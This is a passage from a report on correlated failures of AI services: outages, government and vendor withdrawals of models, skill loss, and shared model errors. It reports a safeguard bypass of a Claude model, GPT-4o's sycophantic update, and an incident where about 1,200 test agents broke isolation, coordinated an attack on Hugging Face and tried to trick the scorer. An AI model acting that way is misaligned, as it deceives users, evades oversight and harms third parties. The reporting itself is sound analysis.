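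The better evidence for a domino effect concerns Google's Gemini. Tauschek cites a report by Ars Technica, a technology news site, that complaints about Gemini and failures of its API rose sharply between about 14:45 and 15:15. The routing error kept people out of ChatGPT during almost exactly the same period. Google never confirmed an outage, but it acknowledged a problem with newly created API keys, the passwords that let a program use the API. Developers switching from another service would have needed new keys. This evidence is only suggestive, because the problem with new keys could have had an unrelated cause.

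That leaves coincidence, and the companies' own figures give a rough idea of how surprising it would be. Over the 90 days to early September, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. If their failures were independent and spread evenly over the day, both would be down together for

0.36% × 0.6% = 0.00216% of the time

which is about 11 minutes a year. The overlap on 3 September used up at least three years' worth. If Grok were available 99.5% of the time, an assumption made only for this example, all three would be down together for about three seconds a year.

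Outages are not spread evenly over the day, though. Engineers change their systems during working hours, when demand is also high, and these companies are all American, with much the same working day. Small incidents are also frequent. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI logged 36 in July and 19 in August, nearly one a day. At that rate, an OpenAI incident would begin in about one in eight periods of three and a half hours, although most would be smaller than the one in September.

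Most likely, Claude and Grok shared at least part of the Memphis failure, and OpenAI's routing error was a separate event on the same morning. This explanation requires only one moderate coincidence, whereas three unrelated failures would require a very large one. If so, a business that used Claude as its main system and Grok as its fallback had no independent backup that morning. A business that used ChatGPT as its fallback for Claude had a working fallback for 77 minutes before both were failing.

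These figures also allow a very rough check on β, the shared fraction of failures. At 99.4% uptime, Anthropic lost about 778 minutes of service in 90 days. Between 34 and 93 of those minutes, or 4% to 12%, overlapped with the ChatGPT outage on 3 September. This is close to the usual 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment. But it counts overlap from any cause, including chance, and rests on a single morning, so it is no basis for planning.

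### How often AI services fail

The longest public record comes from Ookla, a company that measures network performance. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's study of 471 days of American Downdetector reports, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the Amazon and Microsoft clouds. It defined a disruption day as one on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Two services disrupted on the same date counted as two disruption days.

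The four AI services had six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of those 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

The rise is probably real, but the method exaggerates Claude's share of it. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when they became steady. Those quiet months make up about 195 of the 471 days, so the median for the whole period falls among the quietest of the later days. As Claude's user base grew, ordinary problems could push daily reports above ten times that median. ChatGPT already had a huge number of users and a steady flow of complaints, so it needed an enormous spike to exceed ten times its own median. It still had four of the five days with the most reports, including one with about 68,000. The study is good evidence that more people now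 notice when AI services fail, but poor evidence that Claude fails 20 times as often as ChatGPT.

The *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) from IsDown, a firm that monitors companies' own status pages, counted 24 incidents at Anthropic in January 2026, lasting about 89 hours in all, and 14 at OpenAI, lasting about 45 hours. It counted none for Google's Gemini, which may reflect what Google chooses to report more than how reliable Gemini is. IsDown warns against comparing the companies directly because they differ so much in size.

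Eighty-nine hours is 12% of January, but Claude was not unusable for 12% of the month. An incident stays open while any part of the service has trouble, even if most requests succeed. Availability figures try to correct for this, and they are easy to convert into time:

hours lost per year = (1 − availability) × 8,760

An availability of 99.5% means about 44 hours a year without service. The next table applies the formula to the percentages that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, as Notebookcheck and Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) report them.

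| Service and 90-day period | Availability | Hours lost in 90 days | Hours lost in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 | 83 |
| Claude website, to early September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 | 53 |
| Claude API, to early September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, to early September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 | 32 |
| OpenAI API, to early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 | 5 |

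Uptime Institute, which studies the reliability of data centres, calls the April figure substandard for business services. Claude's API lost about half as many hours in the later period, so its reliability may be improving, but two readings are too few to show a trend.

These percentages may understate the downtime a customer experienced. OpenAI reported 100% availability for Codex over a period that included the failure of 3 September, which it listed as affecting four Codex components. The calculation presumably leaves out or rounds away failures that hit only some users. Both companies also average over all their customers and models, so someone who depended on a single troubled model could have lost far more time than the table shows.

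An annual total also doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. Forty-four hours could mean 44 one-hour breaks or a single break of nearly two days. In IsDown's January data, a typical Anthropic incident took 30 to 60 minutes to resolve, but the average was 221 minutes. A few long incidents must have pulled the average up, and those are the ones that disrupt work that can wait an hour or two. Claude had an outage of about seven hours in June 2026, according to IBTimes Australia.

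### Failures outside the model

An AI service can stop working even when nothing is wrong with its model. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API had errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. As service began to recover, the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods disrupted it again. OpenAI's summary did not name the provider, but it was probably Microsoft, whose outage history includes a report from the same day about its West US region.

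A single fault can also disrupt several OpenAI products. In a separate incident, a configuration change made one internal service repeatedly open new connections to a system that several products share. OpenAI reported that its API slowed down and people had trouble logging in to ChatGPT. Codex rejected customers' requests because it wrongly counted them as over the limit. A company that pays for the API and keeps ChatGPT subscriptions as a backup might have lost access to both.

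Some of the failures that Tauschek collects began in the cloud services that AI products rely on. In October 2025, two automatic processes at Amazon interfered with each other and left a database in one region without a working internet address. The failure spread to other Amazon services, lasted more than 14 hours, and disrupted ChatGPT among many others. In June 2025, Google's cloud service copied a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its APIs returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several services, including one that runs AI models, because they relied on outside storage that failed along with Google's cloud. A customer who had bought from both Google and Cloudflare as a safeguard could have been affected by failures at both.

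Cloudflare caused its own failure in November 2025, in much the same way as CrowdStrike had the year before. A database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sent the file throughout its network, and the software that handles traffic failed because the file was too large. The main disruption lasted just over three hours.

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 took down an AI assistant along with the tools people would have used to work around it. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how Outlook email, the Teams meeting service and Copilot all failed. Microsoft blamed the outage partly on a recent server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI and agents had not caused it. Nothing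 suggests that the models behind Copilot had stopped working. But an office worker who lost Copilot also could not email a colleague for help or call a Teams meeting, so for that worker Microsoft was the single point of failure, whichever company's model Copilot was using.

That week also offers a comparison with 3 September. Within days of the Microsoft outage, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States for more than four hours, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and Apple and the National Security Agency had outages. The Trump administration found no sign that the failures were linked, but some may still have had a shared trigger. Researchers had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the National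 Security Agency's outage on that work. Otherwise unconnected organisations can fail in the same week if they are all rushing to fix the same flaw.

### When a fleet of vehicles stops

Unlike a chatbot, a driverless car that stops working may block a junction. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

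In a post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests that a remote employee check its reading of the scene before it continues. The blackout produced so many of these requests at once that employees fell behind, and cars sat waiting for answers. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

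This was a shortage of human help, since the driving software had not crashed. Suppose ten employees each need a minute to answer a request. On a normal day, with a request every minute or two, nobody waits. If 200 cars need help at the same moment, the last one waits 20 minutes in the road. Waymo had enough staff to help cars one at a time, but the blackout left a large part of the fleet needing help at once. Any company that relies on a small team to rescue its AI systems has the same weakness, whether the systems drive cars or approve refunds.

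### Can people take the work back?

People can take over from a failed system only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work. The best-known evidence that skills can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

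*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the centres did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

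The unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. If the tool had failed on an ordinary day, the doctors would have worked under the same conditions as in the second group, so the study comes close to measuring how well they would have done in an outage.

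The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for three months. Critics pointed out that the centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

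The AI-assisted examinations give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than the unaided rate in the same period but lower than the unaided rate before the tool arrived. If the tool helps at all, either the doctors' own skills had declined by more than it could make up, or something else, such as workload or the mix of patients, had lowered the rate with or without the tool. Three months is a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose so much skill. They may have grown used to the tool's prompts and paid less attention on days without it, in which case the loss might reverse quickly once the tool was gone for good.

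A lapse in attention would still matter in a sudden outage, because doctors would see their first patients before they had readjusted. The effect would probably be smaller in tasks like drafting a letter, where people have time to check their work. It could be larger among new staff who have only ever worked with AI, because they would have no earlier skill to recover. The Polish study did not test this, because it included only experienced doctors.

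## What happens when a company or a government withdraws a system?

A withdrawal lasts until the people who decided on it change their minds or everyone who relied on the system has moved to something else, whereas an outage ends when engineers fix the fault. In 2026 a US government order took two Claude models offline worldwide, the Pentagon removed Claude from its own networks, and OpenAI came close to withdrawing its models from a popular coding tool.

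### Two Claude models go offline for 19 days

Anthropic released two versions of one new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

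Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. This directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

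The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government's worry is understandable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities.

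Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the bypass had not unlocked any unusual capability. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although other researchers could repeat the tests. The government lifted the order only after Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, so the decision to lift it doesn't settle whether the order was justified. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

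On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible but did not give a date.

All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers could have built much on it, and most could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure includes everyone who could use it, whether or not they relied on it.

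The effects on deployers are poorly documented. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not say how large it was, and the most detailed discussion is legal advice about what might go wrong. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for its business clients, warned that some software automatically adopts the newest model. A company could have started using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it, and found out only when its sales tool stopped working. The firm also advised clients to check their customer commitments, data rules and validation procedures before sending work to Opus 4.8. A bank might need weeks to approve a change of model, even if changing the name in a settings file took only a minute.

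Keeping an older Claude model as a fallback was enough in June because the order named only two models, but it would not have helped if the government had suspended Anthropic's whole service. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, so there is little basis for guessing how broad the next one might be.

### Why did the Pentagon remove Claude?

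Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon started earlier and lasted much longer. Claude was the first advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and was still the only one in early 2026. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

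Claude had the lowest level of authority, where a system advises and a person decides, but people depended on it heavily. The Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence is the Maven Smart System, run by the software company Palantir. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, Maven passed data to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

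Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to let the military use their tools for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could give the government surveillance powers that the law had not caught up with, and that AI was not precise enough for weapons that target people without human input.

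According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon responded that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that its own policies already restrict autonomous weapons. It offered to acknowledge those rules in writing, but Anthropic rejected the offer, saying that the accompanying legal language let the military disregard them. A senior official told CBS News that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". The Pentagon was worried that a supplier could refuse a lawful use of a critical tool, while Anthropic was worried about a customer limited only by existing law and its own policies.

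On 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give in, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced he would label the company a supply chain risk. He said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon got six months to phase Claude out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the U.S. military used Claude in the strikes.

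The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the notice covered only work done directly for military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers agreed that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. The boundary was still hard to draw. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the question of whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract, and predicts that some contractors will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic completely.

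### How long does it take to replace a model?

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to swap models and install new ones. The magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes and that retraining people would take much longer. But the people working on the Pentagon's transition in March 2026 gave much longer estimates for the technical work too:

- Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).
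- A contractor told Reuters, in a report carried by the radio station WDEZ, that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months.
- Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different jobs. Loading a new model onto a server might well take minutes. The Pentagon then has to certify the new system for classified use. Someone has to rebuild what engineers designed around the old model, and Maven had many prompts and automated workflows that its developers had made with Claude Code. Staff also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much), worried that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement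 made different ones. Her concern is an informed prediction, since nobody measured how long the retraining took.

The Pentagon missed its own deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

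Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon stopped relying on Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said Claude was still widely used until days before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. Kahn blamed the delay on how deeply Claude was built into Maven. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to report a smooth move, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and some may have preferred Claude. Both accounts could be right if Maven's main functions had moved and some staff kept using Claude elsewhere.

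Seven months is probably longer than the technical work required. Some staff deliberately delayed, and the chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would also delay because it expected the two sides to settle. The six-month deadline also gave staff little reason to finish early. On the other hand, the Pentagon chose the timing and kept the old system running while it built the new one, which a deployer in an emergency could not do.

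Reuters did find some evidence of what a sudden loss would be like. In March, as the order to stop using Claude spread through the department, an official said that staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel, such as searching large sets of data. Excel worked as a fallback, but it was slow for a military at war. The contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. The company made that prediction within days of the order, so it is weaker evidence than the Pentagon's actual delays.

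Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI had a deal to put its models on classified networks, and the Pentagon later signed contracts with Google and xAI as well. Michael said relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In March, a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. The models changed a lot between March and September, so the two views may not conflict.

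A good fallback must also connect to the other software that staff use. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on the department's systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not allow staff to build agents or connect a model to their email. The Pentagon can now choose among several models, but a better model on that platform would not have solved the official's problem.

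### What the courts decided

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that enforcing contractual limits in good faith was neither sabotage nor subversion.

The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" should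 cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears beside words like "sabotage". She warned that the government could otherwise use the label against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

According to National Law Review, the ruling would allow the government to label a supplier a risk just because it can cut off customers who don't pay or can send out software updates. Nearly every company that sells AI over the internet can do both. The ruling therefore does not distinguish between a supplier the Pentagon could replace in an afternoon and one that would take seven months to replace, even though that difference determines whether a cutoff would do serious damage.

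National Law Review also warns that the label could cripple a company. Anthropic's case is weak evidence for that so far, because its reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it. A small firm that sold mainly to the military would be in much more danger.

The case was still unresolved in late November 2026. In October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,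 predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also withdraw its models from a customer. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor in mid-August 2026 for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. It pointed out that after Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

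Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, noted that programmers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI's models with their own API keys, but that several of Cursor's most convenient features depended on access through Cursor itself. Losing that access would also have made Cursor more dependent on Grok and Claude, the two it had blamed for its problems on 3 September.

The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and access to the newer GPT-6 models. Neither company disclosed the price. OpenAI did not explain the reversal. Other journalists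 have suggested commercial motives, which Clubic treats as speculation.

The threat could still have harmed Cursor's customers. For 76 days they had to decide whether to prepare for a cutoff that never came, and any preparation was wasted unless it left them with a better fallback. OpenAI had also said that it would give Cursor no new models during the notice period. The best model changes every few months, so a customer limited to older models falls behind even if nothing stops working.

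### Who should be able to switch an AI system off?

The table compares the three withdrawals. The notice period is the one that the decision-maker first announced.

| System | Who decided | Notice | What people could still use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | None | Anthropic's other models | Fable 5 returned after 19 days |
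| Claude at the Pentagon | Trump and Hegseth | Six months | Claude during the phase-out, then other companies' models | Use ended after about seven months |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days | Other companies' models, or OpenAI's with a personal key | OpenAI reversed its decision |

There is a strong case for having such a power. Suppose someone found an easy way past Fable 5's safeguards and posted it online. Anyone could then use a model that Anthropic rates above most human security experts to attack hospitals or banks, and the damage could grow every hour the model stayed on. A quick shutdown might be the only thing that worked in time, and giving customers six months' notice would defeat its purpose.

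The same power allows one decision to cut off everyone who depends on the system, including people who did nothing wrong, and the decision may be mistaken. A simple way to weigh the two dangers is to compare the harm expected each day from leaving a system on with the cost of each day without it. If p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the daily harm if it is, and C is the daily cost to everyone who loses the system, then switching it off is worthwhile when

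p × H > C

Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a system has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage a day. The expected harm is $20 million a day. If deployers have good fallbacks and losing the system costs them $5 million a day, the government should stop the system at once. If they have no fallbacks and the cost is $100 million a day, officials would need to be more than 10% sure that the flaw is real. These numbers are invented, but they show why dependence makes a dangerous system harder to stop. Wider use may also increase the harm from a flaw, because more people can misuse the system, so stopping a widely used system is not always harder to justify. Switching to a fallback faster lowers the cost of losing the system without changing the harm from the flaw, so fallbacks help both deployers and the officials who may need to stop the system.

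The Pentagon's conduct fits this reasoning. Hegseth declared that an urgent national security interest required immediate action against Claude, but the military kept using it for seven months, during a war. Either the danger was not very urgent or losing Claude suddenly would have been worse. A defender of the decision could say the danger was that Claude might someday refuse a critical task, and that phasing it out gradually was a sensible response.

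A government might also withdraw a system to punish the company that makes it. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. They argued that Hegseth announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also warned that AI companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if doing so could get them excluded. The court had already found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its public advocacy, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of such advocacy.

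A provider that can cut off a customer to stop dangerous misuse can also abuse that power to hurt a competitor or win better terms. OpenAI's reasons for leaving Cursor were plausible, but SpaceX was also a rival, and outsiders could not tell how much the rivalry influenced the decision.

Anthropic's position is a reasonable compromise, and it carries some weight because the company had just lost its two newest models to a government order. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. A careful process takes time, so one answer would be to let an emergency order take effect at once but expire unless the government produced its evidence within a few days. The Commerce Department would then have had to explain its case against Fable 5 in June,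 when an explanation could still have shortened the suspension.

Such a review would need an agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon bypass would have scored low on the first. But the companies writing the standard would also have to meet it, so a government would need to run the tests itself or hire an independent tester.

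No order can recall a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Public weights would therefore protect deployers from a provider that cuts them off, as OpenAI planned to do to Cursor. They would not protect deployers from a government that orders its own agencies to stop using the model, as Trump and Hegseth did with Claude. If a model with public weights turned out to be as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, the government could not take it back.

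## Do AI systems make the same mistakes at the same time?

Wrong answers are harder to notice than an outage or a withdrawal, and the harm they do depends on how many systems give the same ones. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they usually have the same flaws. Researchers keep finding that even models from rival companies often make the same mistakes.

### Copies of one model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and one default personality for all of them, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

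OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that steer training towards some kinds of answer and away from others. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal had weakened an existing one that limited flattery. Several other changes may have contributed, though each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone.

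Unlike CrowdStrike, OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users first. Those users liked it, as might be expected when the fault was that the model tried too hard to please people. A staged release catches only the faults that somebody is measuring, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers looked good.

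By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version, so the episode lasted about five days. The fault was fairly easy to notice because users could see the flattery in their own conversations. A subtler fault, such as slightly worse answers to one kind of tax question, could have lasted much longer. Users also had little reason to look for a change, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently.

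Agents can also go wrong together. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The agents sent about 70,000 messages and files and worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test. A security consultant quoted in the report blamed the incident on about 200 impossible test tasks. Before she helped investigate the attack, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

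If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of joining such an attack, about 12 would have joined. Seven hundred is far too many for independent decisions, so something must have pushed many agents in the same direction. Part of the reason was probably that closely related models faced the same kind of task under the same conditions. But the agents also influenced one another. One found publicly exposed login details for Hugging Face and shared them with the group, which is closer to a cascade than to a common cause.

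The incident doesn't show how much each factor contributed. OpenAI's test used more than one model, so the agents were not all exact copies, and about 500 of them did not join the attack. The incident is still a strong warning against estimating the risk from a fleet of agents by testing one agent at a time. A deployer that measured a 1% failure rate that way would have planned for 12 bad agents, when there were 700.

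### Why do separately written programs fail together?

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models existed. One proposed remedy was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately from the same specification and the system follows the majority. Chen and Avizienis based the method on the use of spare hardware, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). If each version fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two of three versions fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. With five versions, a majority fails on about 0.001%.

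In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that different people had written from one specification. Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if failures were independent. This can happen even when programmers do not copy from one another, because people with similar training tend to misread the same passage in the same way, and an ambiguous specification misleads all of them.

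The theorists Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out why independent effort isn't enough. Some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. For two programs that have the same chance of failing on any given input,

P(both fail) = p² + V

where p is the average chance of failure and V is the variance of that chance across inputs. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while on the other 10% each program has a 10% chance of failing. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Independence would put the joint failure rate at 0.01%, but the true rate is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. That is ten times higher, even though each program's failures on a hard input are a matter of its own bad luck.

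Language models probably have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Ghanem points out that models from different companies are trained differently but have typically learned from overlapping public text. He reports that two research teams repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in 2026 and found substantial shared failure. He also cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs contained security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

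### How often do rival models choose the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct measurement. It compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford University's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Leaving out the other questions matters because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

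When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Nearly every pair chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

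Suppose a clinic uses a common safeguard, putting each question to two models and having a doctor look only when they disagree. The doctor then sees every case in which only one model is wrong. When both are wrong, on questions like HELM's, the models give the same answer 60% of the time and the doctor never sees the case. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, the doctor would miss a third of such cases.

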